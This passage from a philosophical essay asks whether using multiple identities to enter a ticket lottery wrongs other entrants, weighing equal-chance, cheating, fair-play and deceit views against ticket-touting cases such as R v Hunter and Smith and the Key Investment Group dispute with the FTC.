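Spiekermann also thinks organisers should spare people the disappointment of learning that their hopes rested on a false belief. In the hall, each loser thought they had a 10% chance but actually had 9.53%, which is unlikely to upset anyone for long. When a scalper floods a draw with so many entries that they win virtually every slot, the other applicants are hoping for something barely possible.

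### Does anyone have a claim to a concert ticket?

The suppliers in the bankruptcy had claims before anyone began dividing the money. Whether fans have any claim to a concert ticket is much less clear. Before announcing the draw, the hall could have auctioned the tickets, given them to its staff or cancelled the concert without wronging the fans.

Wanting something doesn't give a person a claim to it, and even needing it may not. If Piller needs an onion for dinner, a neighbour he has helped in the past might owe him one, but hardly anyone else does. Saunders makes a similar point using a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. If I have a claim-right to something, somebody has a duty to let me have it. If I have only a liberty-right, I do nothing wrong by taking it, but nobody has to help me. Two people who find a casket washed up on a beach have only liberty-rights to it, and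 Saunders thinks it would be fair for one to buy the other out. Before the announcement, fans have at most a liberty to apply. This is a problem for the equal-chances view, because Saunders finds auctions most defensible when people have only liberty-rights.

The clinic is different, Piller writes, because ill people in a society like ours have a claim to be seen by a doctor, however the clinic books its appointments. If the clinic let everybody enter its draw as often as they liked, someone who entered 50 times would break no rule, but the system would still be unfair to patients too ill or too busy to enter more than once. If a concert hall did the same, people would probably just think it was a silly way to sell tickets.

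Housing can be like the clinic when a public body has a duty to house the people who apply, although their needs may differ too much for a plain draw to be fair. Visas are a harder case, because a person may badly need to leave one country without another country owing them the right to settle, and people disagree about what states owe to outsiders. But someone whom the law already allows to apply for a visa surely has a claim to an interview, so the applicants were owed the consular appointments that scalpers sold for up to $500, even if they were not owed the visa itself. The line therefore depends on whether the organiser already had a duty to the people applying, and it does not neatly separate necessities from luxuries.

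The announcement may change the fans' position. Suppose someone brings a spare cake to the office and tells everyone that all their names will go into a hat for it. If the owner leaves Tom's name out because Tom is annoying, Tom seems to have a real grievance. He had no claim to the cake, which the owner could have taken home, but the announcement gave him a claim to be in the hat on the same terms as everyone else. The obvious explanation is that the owner made something like a promise. In sketching the reasons that Broome's theory would cover, Hooker includes agreements alongside need and desert.

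If that is right, the hall never owed anyone a ticket, but after its announcement it owes every entrant one chance in a draw with one entry each. Step 1 of the argument should then say that everyone has an equal claim to a chance. The chance is now what the hall promised, not a surrogate for something else, and the hall can provide it in full. Oddly, this means a lottery for a luxury can be perfectly fair while a lottery for medical appointments is only second best, because the patients who lose still go without something they were due. This view also avoids Wasserman's objection, at least for announced draws, because a promise to give someone a chance is still a promise even if chances have no fairness value of their own.

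A drawback of this version is that it entitles people to equal chances only to the extent that the organiser announced them. If the hall had invited people to enter as often as they liked, someone with 50 entries would have taken nothing that it had promised to anyone else. If it had announced two entries for members and one for everybody else, non-members could not object on this ground to members having twice the chance.

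Another difficulty is that only the hall made the promise. If Tom's colleagues have claims to equal treatment, those claims are against the owner of the cake, and it is unclear why another person in the draw should have to respect them.

A third person sometimes clearly wrongs you by taking what someone else promised you. Suppose I promise to leave you a ticket at the door, and a stranger gives your name and takes it. The stranger promised you nothing, but has wronged you as well as fooling the doorkeeper. Now suppose I promise to buy you a ticket, and a stranger ahead of me in the queue buys the last one. That stranger has also kept you from getting what I promised, but hasn't wronged you. You miss the concert either way, so the difference must lie in how the stranger got the ticket.

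The same goes for the hall. Its announcement may give the 999 a claim to equal chances, but anyone who argues that the evader wrongs them, rather than only interfering with the hall's plans, has to explain what is wrong with the evader's method. One possible explanation is that the evader gains an unfair advantage by breaking a rule that the others keep.

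## The view that it is cheating

A poker player who hides an ace up a sleeve wrongs the other players, even though the casino wrote the rules and the players promised each other nothing. Someone who enters the hall's draw under several identities may wrong the other 999 entrants in the same way. If so, it doesn't matter that only the hall promised them equal chances, because people who take part in something under shared rules can cheat one another.

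The legal theorist Stuart Green (2004), in *Cheating*, found that moral theorists had almost completely ignored the subject. On his definition, a cheater breaks a fair rule that officials enforce even-handedly, and intends to gain an advantage over somebody with whom they have a cooperative, rule-governed relationship.

### Green's conditions

For Green, cheating involves breaking a rule that requires people to do something, as "one entry per person" does. "Most people enter once" only describes what they do, and "please consider entering only once" leaves the choice to them. Green also excludes rules that define a practice, such as the rule that bishops move diagonally in chess. An entry limit doesn't seem to be like that, because the draw still works when somebody breaks the limit, and the evader's tickets still get people in.

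The rule must also govern what participants do, not just what officials decide. Suppose the hall never announced a limit but told its staff to delete the second of any two entries from the same payment card. An entrant who got a second entry past the staff would not have broken any rule addressed to entrants.

The hall announced its limit, which applies equally to everyone and is easy to follow. The limit seems fair, at least if the hall was right to treat the entrants as equals. If the hall cancelled strangers' extra entries but accepted its sponsors', it would have trouble calling the strangers cheats.

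Green's requirement of intent excuses a fan who forgets having entered and enters again. Fenwick (2011), in *The Moral Content of “White Collar” Crime*, reports that Green does not count profiting from good fortune or hard-earned skill as cheating, as opposed to deliberately creating an unfair advantage. A fan whose form is recorded twice because of a fault on the hall's website is lucky, but if the fan then finds the fault and triggers it another 48 times, those further entries are not due to luck.

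On advantage, Green adds that cheats and their victims typically compete for a limited resource, so one side gains what the other loses. Fenwick gives the example of someone who pushes into a supermarket queue. The draw fits this pattern exactly, since the evader's average gain is the other entrants' loss. Opening a second account to get a well-stocked shop's new-customer discount twice fits less well, because the shop is the only party the customer could be cheating.

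Green does not think cheating requires deception. He thinks we would say a driver who passes a traffic jam in the emergency lane is cheating, even though the driver does it in full view. Fenwick finds this one example unpersuasive and points out that English dictionaries include some element of concealment in their definitions. But if the hall had held its draw with paper slips and a box in the lobby, and someone had dropped in 50 slips with their real name on each, the people watching would surely have called that cheating, although nobody would have been fooled.

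### The goal of the activity

The moral philosopher Bernard Gert, who included "do not cheat" among ten basic moral rules, defined cheating a little differently, as breaking the rules of a public system in order to gain the goal built into it. All participants in a public system, such as a game, can know its rules and can reasonably accept them as a guide. The built-in goal of a race is to finish first, and that of the hall's draw is to get a ticket.

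Both definitions cover the evader. They also cover a scalper, who wants tickets, though only to sell them. They may differ on a broker who already holds tickets to the concert and floods the draw with entries only to make the concert look popular and raise resale prices. The broker breaks the rule to gain an advantage over other people, which may meet Green's definition, but isn't trying to win the draw.

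Gert's account also explains why it matters whether people can find out the rule. A lodger who had no way of knowing that FIFA applied its household limit by postal address, or no way of knowing what the landlord had bought, could exceed the limit without cheating.

### Free riding on other people's restraint

Neither definition quite explains why cheating wrongs the people who keep the rule. One explanation is the principle of fair play, which philosophers have mostly used to argue that citizens should obey the law. *The Free Rider Problem*, Garrett Cullity's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a version H. L. A. Hart proposed in 1955, in which people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict their freedom, and those who have kept the rules have a right that anyone who benefits should keep them too. John Rawls later added that the arrangement must be just, and that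 people are bound only if they have voluntarily accepted its benefits or taken advantage of its opportunities.

Tosi (2018), in *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, gives the example of a train with no ticket barrier. A passenger who boards without buying a ticket enjoys a service that other people's fares make possible, and claims a freedom that those who paid have given up.

In the draw, people contribute by not filing extra entries instead of by paying in. Cullity calls this a constraint case, like limiting pollution. The evader's 50 entries win an average of 4.77 tickets when everyone else files one. If 100 people, including the evader, each file 50, that average drops to 0.85. It drops to 0.20 if 500 people do it and to 0.10 if all 1,000 do, which is the same as when everyone files one entry. So the evader gains from extra entries only because most people don't file them.

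Free riding often does no measurable harm. For example, someone who rides a half-empty train without a ticket leaves the other passengers no worse off. Cullity writes that the usual objection is unfairness. The complaint is that free riders take a privilege while relying on others not to, whether or not anyone is worse off. That complaint would apply even to someone who files one extra lottery entry and lowers everyone else's chance of winning by a hundredth of a percentage point.

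Using multiple identities works only because other people don't do it, but the same is true of setting an alarm to get to the front of a queue. Relying on others not to do the same thing therefore isn't enough to make someone a free rider.

Hart's principle protects people who restrict themselves to follow a shared rule. Many of the 999 would presumably have filed more entries if the hall had allowed it, and held back because it didn't. The people who stayed in bed were free to set an alarm, and they didn't stay there to follow a shared rule.

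A thousand strangers competing for 100 tickets can be described as a joint enterprise, even though each would gain if the others didn't enter. By keeping to one entry each, they all benefit from a draw in which nobody has to add entries to keep up with the others. Like the passengers on the train, they didn't write the rules. But for Tosi, the rules work like the terms of a contract, and people become bound by them when they accept the benefits.

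Tosi also notes that someone can owe the same thing to different people for different reasons. A passenger may owe the fare to the train company, having agreed to pay it, and to the other passengers as a matter of fair play. Likewise, the evader may owe it to the hall to follow the rule, having agreed to it, and to the other 999 entrants as a matter of fair play. If so, the other entrants have a complaint of their own, which the hall's promise alone didn't give them.

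### Does choosing to enter create a duty?

Robert Nozick attacked Hart's principle in 1974 with examples of benefits that nobody had asked for. In one, a group throws books into people's houses and demands payment. In another, a group sets up a public address system to entertain the neighbourhood and insists that everyone take a turn as disc jockey. Nozick thought that people could fairly refuse, and that it was unfair to demand something from them in return.

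This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base a duty to obey the state on fair play, since people can hardly avoid the benefits of living under a government. It matters much less for the draw, because nobody gets a chance of a ticket without applying. The people in Nozick's examples don't meet Rawls's requirement of voluntary acceptance, but the evader, who applied 50 times, seems to.

The evader might answer that they accepted a chance of a ticket but never accepted the limit. The philosopher Jiafeng Zhu would say that train passengers tacitly agree to pay by getting on. Tosi finds that implausible, because walking past the ticket machine is about as clear a sign as there could be that someone does not agree to pay. Tosi thinks passengers owe the fare anyway if they want the benefit, know the rules that come with it and gain more from it than they lose by following the rules. If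 the duty depended on agreement, the evader could escape it by privately refusing to agree.

The argument that people chose to enter is weaker when they badly need what is on offer. Someone who needs a visa interview to join their family hasn't really volunteered to use the consulate's booking system. Hart's defenders argue that people can have a duty to contribute even to benefits they can't refuse. In one of their examples, tigers threaten a village and everyone is asked to collect wood for a fence. Refusing to help seems unfair even though nobody can opt out of the protection, because the fence is worth far more to each villager than the work it takes, and the villagers share the work fairly. The visa applicant's position is somewhere between the concertgoer's and the villager's. Needing the interview badly doesn't obviously cancel a duty to other applicants who need one just as much.

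An evader might also argue that buying 50 phone numbers and risking a ban amounts to bearing a fair share of the burden. Some critics of the fair-play principle argue that a person can bear a fair share without following the rules, and one suggests that a severe enough risk of punishment counts. Tosi replies that the rules determine what each person owes, just as a contract does. A builder who agreed to mend the roof can't paint the door instead. The phone numbers are an especially poor substitute because the money goes to a phone company, not to the other entrants.

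A harder case is a rule that seems to do no good. In an example from Michael Huemer, a lifeboat is sinking, and the passenger in charge orders everyone to bail out water, pray to Poseidon, whip themselves and pay $50 to a political ally. Huemer thinks fairness requires only the bailing. Flatmates whom FIFA's household limit treats as a family might similarly argue that fairness doesn't require them to follow it.

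Tosi answers that people often disagree about which rules are useful, and that they couldn't cooperate if each of them were bound only by the useful ones. The rules have to work as a whole. This is convincing for a limit that counts a few people clumsily, but less so for the $50. Tosi also accepts, though, that a scheme can be unfair enough to release people from any duty to play fair.

### From effort to cheating

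Sport raises the same question of how far people may go to beat each other. MacRae, in *A functional analysis of cheating and corruption in sports*, draws on Joseph Heath's observation that contests suspend some of the ordinary rules of considerate behaviour. A kicker about to win a football game shouldn't stop to wonder how it would feel to lose that way. So a buyer who misses out because somebody else set an alarm has lost something, but, as with losing a race, the loss alone is not grounds for complaint.

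Like effort and skill, a fast internet connection is an innocent advantage, though it may depend more on money than on either. Tosi separates fair play from fairness in general with the example of a high school basketball game between a rich district and a poor one. The rich school's advantages may be unjust, but its players can still play fair. Fair play would be impossible if one team had to shoot at a smaller hoop. A fast connection is like the rich school's training facilities. Unequal connection speeds may be a good reason to hold a draw instead of an online race, but a person with a fast connection still counts as one buyer.

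Gamesmanship means trying to win by tricks that the rules don't forbid, such as talking to opponents to put them off. The philosopher Nicholas Dixon, as summarised in Human Kinetics' *competition and fair play*, describes cheating as deceitful rule-breaking and treats winning by cunning as a separate way for a contest to go wrong. In The Philosophers' Magazine's *Foul Play*, David Papineau recalls a 1981 cricket match in which New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball. The Australian bowler rolled it along the ground so that the batsman couldn't hit it far enough. The laws of cricket allowed this, but almost everyone thought it disgraceful.

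Paying someone to stand in a queue is probably gamesmanship. A buyer who takes over one place and buys one person's allowance stays within the limit, but has used money to avoid the waiting that makes a queue seem fair. If the organiser says that people must queue for themselves, the buyer is breaking a rule. Someone who hires ten people to buy ten allowances for them is getting round the limit, just as they would by using ten accounts.

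Sometimes it is hard to say whether a trick is within the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) describes a baseball game in 1887 in which a player who had just scored blocked the catcher so that a teammate could score too. The rules banned only runners from interfering, and he was no longer a runner. The umpire called the teammate out anyway, because otherwise the game could have turned into a wrestling match. Philosophers who hold that a sport includes the principles behind its rules think the umpire was right. They would presumably also object to the marathon teams "What the Hill?" and "What the Hill?!" if these were one group entering twice.

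A strategic foul, unlike gamesmanship, openly breaks a rule. A basketball team that is a point behind with twenty seconds left will foul an opponent to stop the clock. The referee calls the foul, the other team gets its free throws and, according to Papineau, nobody thinks any worse of the player. In effect, the team accepts a penalty that benefits its opponents in exchange for stopping the clock. Strict formalists, who think a sport consists only of its written rules, still object to these fouls.

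The risk of losing the extra entries is hard to treat as a price for them. If the hall catches a second account, it may only cancel it, which leaves the evader with the one entry they were always allowed. If the hall doesn't catch it, the other entrants get nothing to make up for their lower chances. The hall could put a real price on extra entries by selling them for a dollar each, as in a raffle. Buying 50 would then not be cheating, though poorer fans might wish the hall had kept the limit.

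A second account in a one-entry draw counts as cheating, even if it makes very little difference and a fast connection would make far more difference in an online queue. But if the limit applies to accounts and the organiser lets people open several, the second account breaks no rule and is closer to gamesmanship.

Unlike a win in sport, a win in a draw isn't earned. This matters because MacRae thinks that cheating, in central cases, is a way to get a victory without earning it. Rosie Ruiz, for example, appeared to win the 1980 Boston Marathon after joining the race less than a mile from the finish, which spared her the training and nearly all of the running. The hall's draw doesn't test stamina or devotion, so an evader isn't avoiding a test. The one-entry rule protects equal chances, and the case for calling the evader a cheat has to rest on that.

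### Unfair advantage and broken rules

Under Green's definition, a cheater must aim at an advantage but need not gain one, so an evader who files 50 entries and wins nothing has still cheated. MacRae denies that cheating has to involve an unfair advantage over one's opponents at all. Suppose two teams deliberately injure each other's best player, and the two players are equally good. Neither team gains an advantage over the other, but MacRae thinks both have cheated, because they have stopped the injured players from competing and spoiled the contest for the spectators.

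If that is right, unequal chances can't fully explain why extra entries are wrong. Two fans who each secretly file 50 entries have no advantage over each other, but both have cheated everyone who filed one. Even with nobody left who kept the rule, the teams in MacRae's example damaged something that spectators had come to see. But if everybody in the draw files 50 entries, it isn't clear whom any one of them has cheated.

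Papineau objects that a player can break a rule and still play fairly. Players of each sport have their own idea of what is acceptable, which may be stricter or looser than the rulebook. Papineau repeats a story about a man who would rather die than cheat at golf, but sometimes cheated at cricket and cheated all the time at football. In Papineau's view, players must accept the referee's authority, but beyond that they have no general duty to keep the rules. If a foul is wrong, that is because it is nasty or unfair, not just because a rule forbids it.

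An evader could use this argument and say that everyone knows people enter twice, and that the hall can cancel any duplicates it finds. That might be a reasonable defence among friends who all expected it. But the 999 didn't expect it, and many of them kept to one entry because they thought the others would. Even an accepted custom can be a bad one. Players could have a custom of never passing the ball to a black teammate, as critics point out in response to the theory that a sport's customs decide what is fair.

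Fenwick's main objection to Green is similar. If cheating means breaking a fair rule, calling something cheating can't show that the rule is fair. The charge is strong against someone who gets round a limit that gives everybody a chance at scarce tickets. It is much weaker if the limit exists only to make customers register for a mailing list, because keeping to it then mostly benefits the seller.

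Fenwick also thinks that Green's definition of cheating misses something important by excluding deceit. In 2004 the Japanese railway company Seibu was breaking a stock exchange rule against concentrated ownership. Its main shareholder, Kokudo, had hidden this by holding some of its Seibu shares in the names of former employees, so that it appeared to own 43% of the company when it owned 65%. Yoshiaki Tsutsumi, who controlled both companies, then persuaded business contacts to buy some of the shares by saying that he wanted closer ties with them. A court convicted him of insider trading and false reporting. Fenwick doubts that Tsutsumi was competing with the buyers for anything, as Green's account would suggest he was, and thinks the more obvious wrong was that he had lied to them.

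## Entering under a false name as deceit

By sending the hall a form in the name of Pat Smith, the evader tells it that someone called Pat Smith wants a ticket. No such person exists, and the other 48 extra forms are false in the same way. On the deceit view, these false statements are the main thing wrong with the extra entries. The hall is trying to give each person one chance and thinks it has done so, but it has given the evader 50 because it believed the forms.

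This gives a simple reason for treating the alarm clock differently. The woman who gets up early for a first-come, first-served sale may take a ticket from someone slower, but she doesn't lie to anyone. It also explains why the stranger who gives your name at the door and takes the ticket I had left for you is different from the one who buys the last ticket ahead of me in the queue, since only the first pretends to be someone else.

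The evader lies only to the hall. The other 999 entrants never see the forms, so it is unclear why they should have a complaint of their own.

Suppose two people apply for a job and one forges a reference. Only the employer reads it, but if the employer would otherwise have hired the other applicant, that applicant has a complaint against the forger for tricking the employer into making the wrong choice. Similarly, the hall turned away four or five displaced entrants because the evader had misled it. The people who would have lost anyway have a smaller complaint, that the evader tricked the hall into giving them slightly worse odds than it meant to.

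Under the *Fraud Act 2006*, it is an offence in English law to make a false representation dishonestly, intending to make a gain or to cause someone else a loss. The representation can be implied or made to a machine, so the offence can apply even if the entry form doesn't ask whether the applicant has entered before and only a computer reads it. According to the *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, someone who pays with a card they have no authority to use commits the offence whether or not the merchant believes them.

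For the other entrants, though, it matters whether the hall believes the lie. If the hall spots the 49 extra forms and deletes them before the draw, the evader has still lied, but everyone else's chance of winning is unchanged.

### R v Hunter and Smith

Peter Hunter and David Smith were English ticket touts. Their company, BZZ Limited, bought tickets from sites such as Ticketmaster and resold them at a profit. National Trading Standards, the consumer protection body that prosecuted them, says they used at least 97 names, 88 postal addresses and more than 290 email addresses to get round the sellers' limits. All the email accounts forwarded to a single address. Some of the personal details belonged to other people. Hunter and Smith also used bots, programs that can make many purchases at once. In 2017 the two men bought more than 750 tickets to see Ed Sheeran.

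Peter Hunter and David Thomas Smith spent about £4 million on tickets and took in more than £10.8 million in the 30 months to December 2017, according to the court's press summary (Judiciary UK, *Regina v Peter Hunter & David Thomas Smith*).

A jury at Leeds Crown Court convicted Hunter and Smith in 2020. Hunter went to prison for four years and Smith for two and a half, and a judge later ordered them to pay back nearly £6.2 million. The main charge was fraudulent trading. Corporate Law and Governance's *Fraudulent trading under section 993 of the Companies Act 2006* (2021) quotes the section, which applies to anyone who knowingly takes part in carrying on a company's business "for any fraudulent purpose".

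Two of the four counts concerned the people who bought from Hunter and Smith. The men had sold them tickets without warning that an organiser might cancel them, and had also sold tickets that the company did not yet own. Another count was for possessing the bots and other people's payment cards. The remaining count, about how the company got its tickets, is the closest to the hall's draw. Pollstar, a live-music trade magazine, reports that this charge included fraudulently reducing the number of tickets that consumers could buy at face value. The charge therefore covered the effect on fans who missed out, although Hunter and Smith had never told them anything.

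They had misled the sellers. According to Judiciary UK, the false representation was that each purchaser was an individual consumer who meant to use the tickets personally. The prosecution argued that the sellers would have refused to sell if they had known who was buying and why.

### What the prosecution had to prove

Pollstar reports that a defence barrister at the trial admitted that his client had broken the sellers' terms but denied that this was a crime. Breaking a contract usually isn't a crime, and James and Osborn had already asked in *Criminalising contract* (2016) whether the criminal law should apply to touts who break ticket conditions.

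The defence also argued that nobody had been fooled. Hunter and Smith said they had used the cards of friends and family with permission, according to EMM Legal's *Ticket Touts Beware*, and that their methods had no victims. They said ticket sites knew what touts were doing and encouraged it. Resale sites called them "trusted" sellers, and one gave them a scanner so that they could resell digital tickets under new barcodes. Primary sellers owned or partnered with three of the four biggest resale sites. If a seller knows that dozens of its customers are the same two men, it is hard to say that the men have deceived it.

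In November 2021 the Court of Appeal rejected Hunter and Smith's appeals. Pollstar's *Appeals Rejected* quotes the judges as finding no evidence that all the sellers had connived with touts, and some evidence that certain sellers had worked hard to stop them. The judges said that if collusion was as common as Hunter and Smith claimed, the ticket market seemed to involve a great deal of criminal fraud, and prosecutors should consider pursuing others too.

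The judges also held that the prosecution had to prove that the company had a fraudulent purpose, that the two men knowingly took part, and that they were dishonest. It did not have to prove an intention to deceive, that the men had put anyone's property at risk, or that anyone had suffered a loss. The judges said that the men could have been charged as soon as they had the bots, the cards and a system of false identities, before they used the system to buy any tickets. The judges did think that the business had caused real harm, as the law firm Fieldings Porter notes, but the convictions did not depend on that harm.

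In March 2026 the Court of Appeal relied on its own earlier ruling in *R v John Beckett*, a case about the dishonest selling of loft insulation. It repeated that deception is often the main evidence of fraud but is not the same thing. The test of dishonesty is what ordinary decent people would think, given what the defendant knew.

The case of Hunter and Smith therefore gives the deceit view only limited support. The judges plainly thought that the two men had tricked the ticket sellers, but they defined the offence more broadly than lying. Jonathan Sandiford, the barrister who led the prosecution, quotes the judges in his account, *R v Hunter & Smith*, as finding "a deliberate and systemic lack of candour" towards both sellers and buyers. Baker (2022), in *Cyber-Ticket Touting as Fraudulent Trading*, argues that the offence requires the business itself to be an instrument of fraud, and that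 if it is, a court need not analyse each lie the business told. None of this settles what is wrong with one fan entering a draw twice.

### Were the ticket terms unfair?

Hunter and Smith also argued that the ticket restrictions were unfair to consumers and so had no legal force. If so, perhaps it did not matter how they got round the purchase limit.

The judges disagreed with Hunter and Smith. Sandiford explains that they found that consumers could understand the restrictions, and that these served the legitimate purpose of protecting consumers from touts, who could otherwise operate almost with impunity. The judges also held that a ticket was a licence under a contract, and that its conditions still applied when it changed hands. Hunter and Smith had treated it as property that its owner could sell like any other.

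This does not make every restriction fair. A ban on resale may stop touts but still be hard on a fan who falls ill the day before the concert. The CMA, the UK's competition regulator, told organisers in its *Open letter to event organisers* how to lower the risk that it would take action against them over unfair resale terms. A purchase limit is easier to defend, since most fans never want more tickets than it allows.

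The fairness of a rule also affects how bad it is to lie to get round it. Suppose a hall quietly threw out every application with a foreign-sounding surname. A fan who gave a different surname would be lying to the hall, but the other entrants could hardly object to this fan entering the draw.

### A second entry that hides nothing

Suppose the hall's rules allow one entry per person, but its website accepts more. A fan who knows the rule enters twice under the same name and email address. After the second form, the website confirms that she now has two entries. Both appear together in the hall's records, where anyone on the staff can see them.

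It is hard to find a lie here, because the fan has openly told the hall that she is the same person entering again. One could argue that submitting any entry form implies that the sender is following the rules, but it would be odd to say that she has also denied entering before.

The odds are the same as if she had put an invented name on the second form, and she has still taken advantage of the others' restraint. They seem to have much the same complaint against her as they would if she had lied. So deceit can't be what makes extra entries wrong in every case.

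The fan may reply that by accepting her second entry, the hall showed it had dropped the limit. Even if an organiser can drop a rule by failing to enforce it, the other entrants have not heard about any change and are still following the rule the hall announced.

The other entrants believe that everyone has one chance because the hall told them so, which counts against rescuing the deceit view by saying that she misled them. If the hall knows about the double entries and still advertises a draw with one entry each, the hall is the one misleading them. The same goes for any ticket site that was in league with Hunter and Smith while advertising a limit to the public. The touts would not have deceived that site, but the fans who missed out would have had just as much to complain about, and could have blamed the site as well as the touts.

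The UK government has proposed a rule that would not depend on deceit either. It plans to stop people reselling more tickets to an event than the original seller allowed them to buy, and someone could break that rule without giving a false name. The government says it wants to give a wide range of fans fair access and to stop resellers from buying up large numbers of tickets.

### One entry under a false name

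Suppose a woman is hiding from a violent former partner. She enters the hall's draw once, under the false name "Jane Miller", and will use the ticket herself if she wins.

A woman who enters a hall's lottery once under a false name has told the hall something false, and the hall may have grounds to object if, for example, it needs real names for security. But the other entrants have lost nothing, because their chances are the same as if she had used her own name.

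The case becomes harder if the hall cancels any entry it finds under a false name. If she wins, she gets a ticket that the hall, had it known the truth, would have given to the next person on its list. That person is in the same position as the job applicant who lost out to someone with a forged reference. The prosecution's argument about Hunter and Smith applies too, since the seller would not have sold to her if it had known who she was.

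Yet she doesn't seem to have wronged the next person on the list. The hall held the draw for people like her, and she took only the one chance it meant each of them to have. The next person would have been lucky if the hall had found her out, but had no right to that luck. So it isn't enough to ask whether the organiser would have decided differently if it had known the truth.

By contrast, suppose the draw is open only to town residents, and someone from elsewhere enters with a false local address. This person has also made just one entry, but the residents do have a complaint, because the lie got an outsider into a draw meant for them.

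"Jane Miller" has no more than her proper chance, whereas the outsider has a chance reserved for residents, and the evader who invents Pat Smith has an extra one. To work out which lies wrong the other entrants, we have to know what chance each person should have had. The deceit view doesn't settle this, so we have to rely on the hall's rules, or on the idea that people with equal claims should have equal chances. The evader got the extra chance by lying, but the lie doesn't explain why the other entrants were entitled to object to that chance.

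### What the lie adds

For the other entrants, then, deceit seems to make the wrong worse rather than cause it. If a fan enters twice under her own name, the hall can find the second entry by sorting its list and delete it before the draw. It can't do that if the second entry is in the name of Pat Smith. The lie makes the unfairness harder to correct, and it leads the hall to assure the losers, sincerely, that everyone had one entry.

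A borrowed identity can do more harm than an invented one. Suppose the evader enters a colleague's name and email address without asking. When the colleague tries to enter, the website may reject the form because it already has an entry from that address. If it does, the colleague loses the whole 10% chance, whereas the evader's 49 extra entries reduce most people's chances by only about half a percentage point. A colleague who had agreed to lend the name would have no complaint, but the hall and the other entrants would be no better off.

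Deceit better explains why the organiser has a complaint. The customer who opens a second account to get a new-customer discount twice takes nothing from other shoppers, but the shop can object to their pretending to be someone new. If everyone in the hall's draw files 50 entries, their chances are equal again, but they have still sent the hall 49,000 false forms.

However, the number of lies is a poor guide to how much the other entrants lose. Suppose the hall lets one person enter a whole family and asks how many people in it want a ticket. The evader, who lives alone, types "50". The other 999 people lose as much from this one lie as they would have if the evader had made up 49 names.

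## The view that it is ordinary competition

The other 999 entrants can object to the evader's extra chances only if they were entitled to something better. A defender of multiple entry thinks they weren't. The hall was selling $20 tickets that many people would have paid $70 for, and some people took more trouble than others to get one. The defender sees filling in 50 forms as one more way of taking trouble.

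### No right to a cheap ticket

The defender starts with the difficulty already raised for the equal-chances view, that before the hall announced its draw, no fan had a claim to a ticket, let alone to one at $50 less than it would fetch. On this view, the discount is a gift from the hall to whoever gets it, and someone who misses out on a gift is no worse off than before.

The defender also thinks the purchase limit is the hall's own rule, so only the hall can complain when someone breaks it. If a cinema forbids customers to bring their own popcorn and someone smuggles in a bag, the cinema can throw them out, but the people in the next row have no complaint. Three of the five reasons for low prices that GAO heard from artists and promoters were commercial, and on this view fans have no duty to serve a band's commercial interests, such as selling T-shirts.

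Limits can also be clumsy. A couple with four children need six seats, and a limit of two stops them from going together, while a single person who is mildly curious can buy a spare. Resale helps people like this couple, as well as anyone who was at work when the sale opened, because they can still get in if they pay more.

### How a ticket broker argues

Key Investment Group's *Complaint* (2025) makes much of this argument in legal form. The firm, a Maryland broker, allegedly used 49 accounts to buy tickets for one Taylor Swift concert. In July 2025 it sued the FTC, which was about to sue it under the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016. The Act bans getting round the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce their posted limits.

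The firm says that its staff use many accounts, often under pseudonyms, and that practically the whole resale trade does too. It says this keeps the tickets in other accounts safe if a hacker breaks into one, and that separate names make purchases and refunds easier to track. These are good reasons for keeping tickets in several accounts after buying them, but they don't explain why each account should count as another customer when the sale opens.

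Key Investment Group also presents itself as hard-working. It says that it uses no bots, that its employees often wait for hours in Ticketmaster's online queue and may find nothing left when they reach the front, and that it sometimes resells tickets at a loss. But its account of the queue makes this look less like competing harder. The firm says it can't jump the queue because Ticketmaster decides each account's place and doesn't go by arrival time, so an account that joins at 10:03 can end up behind one that joins at 10:04.

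If Ticketmaster assigns places in its queue at random, every account is an entry in a lottery. In a queue of 10,000 accounts, a fan with one account will on average be about 5,000th, while the best placed of a buyer's 49 accounts will be about 200th.

The firm says its staff never buy more tickets per account than Ticketmaster allows, and that an outside analysis found it kept to posted limits in at least about 98% of cases. This is compatible with what the FTC alleges about the Taylor Swift concert, because the two sides disagree about whether to count tickets per account or per customer. The 273 tickets average between five and six per account, which is within the limit of six, but the total is more than 45 times what a single customer could buy.

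*FTC Targets Secondary Ticketing Industry for BOTS Act Violations* (Moderelli, 2025) reports the firm's complaint that the FTC applies limits to whole companies instead of individuals, which would put nearly every Fortune 500 company in breach. That worry is fair for a company that buys seats for its staff. If limits apply to individuals, perhaps 20 employees may each buy the full allowance, but that wouldn't cover an account in the name of someone who doesn't exist.

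Key Investment Group quotes a Senate report on the Act to show that Congress was worried only about bots. The passage describes software that buys tickets using "as many names, addresses, and credit card numbers as necessary" to look like separate buyers. A fan who loses a seat this way has lost it whether a program or an employee typed in the names, regardless of what the Act forbids. Randy Nichols, a music industry commentator whom Moderelli quotes, calls the firm's methods "functionally no different" from using bots.

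The firm's broadest argument is that an FTC win would give the few large companies that first sell tickets an effective monopoly. Fans have reason to distrust those companies. Bhave and Budish report that Ticketmaster's own resale business handled $1.2 billion of tickets in 2015, with fees of about 20–25% of the full resale price. They suggest that Ticketmaster may earn more by sharing the brokers' profits than by ending them. That is a reason to protect resale, and perhaps to regulate Ticketmaster, but it doesn't justify one buyer posing as 49. A separate question is whether a seller that tolerates such accounts can still enforce its limit against anyone.

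### What happened when artists auctioned tickets

Economists offer better evidence for this view than brokers do. Bhave and Budish studied the 576 concerts in all 22 tours that began in 2007 and used Ticketmaster's auctions. Bidders offered a price per ticket, the highest bidders got the best seats, and winners paid what they had bid. Ticketmaster supplied the fixed price it would otherwise have charged for each seat. To find out what the seats were worth to a reseller, the researchers collected eBay sales for the same concert, section and row, and found matches for 8,425 winning bids.

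At the auction price, which averaged about $274, a reseller's average profit fell from about $136 a ticket to $6.07, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even the most experienced bidders, who had each won at least ten auctions, made only $19.49 a ticket. The auctions raised $16.9 million in total, while fixed prices would have raised $8.5 million for the same tickets.

This is good evidence that resale profits come from low prices. The defender can fairly say that organisers who price tickets this low leave a large profit for anyone who gets one, and that they know how to remove that profit.

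Bhave and Budish's comparison of two prices doesn't show that extra entries are harmless, because they didn't compare a draw in which everyone kept to one entry with a draw that somebody flooded. An auction makes extra names useless, since a broker with 50 of them still has to outbid the fans for each ticket, but those fans also have to pay the full market price. The American Economic Association's *Market design and live events* (2023), which introduces an interview with Budish, warns that consumers are unlikely to feel the benefits of auctions.

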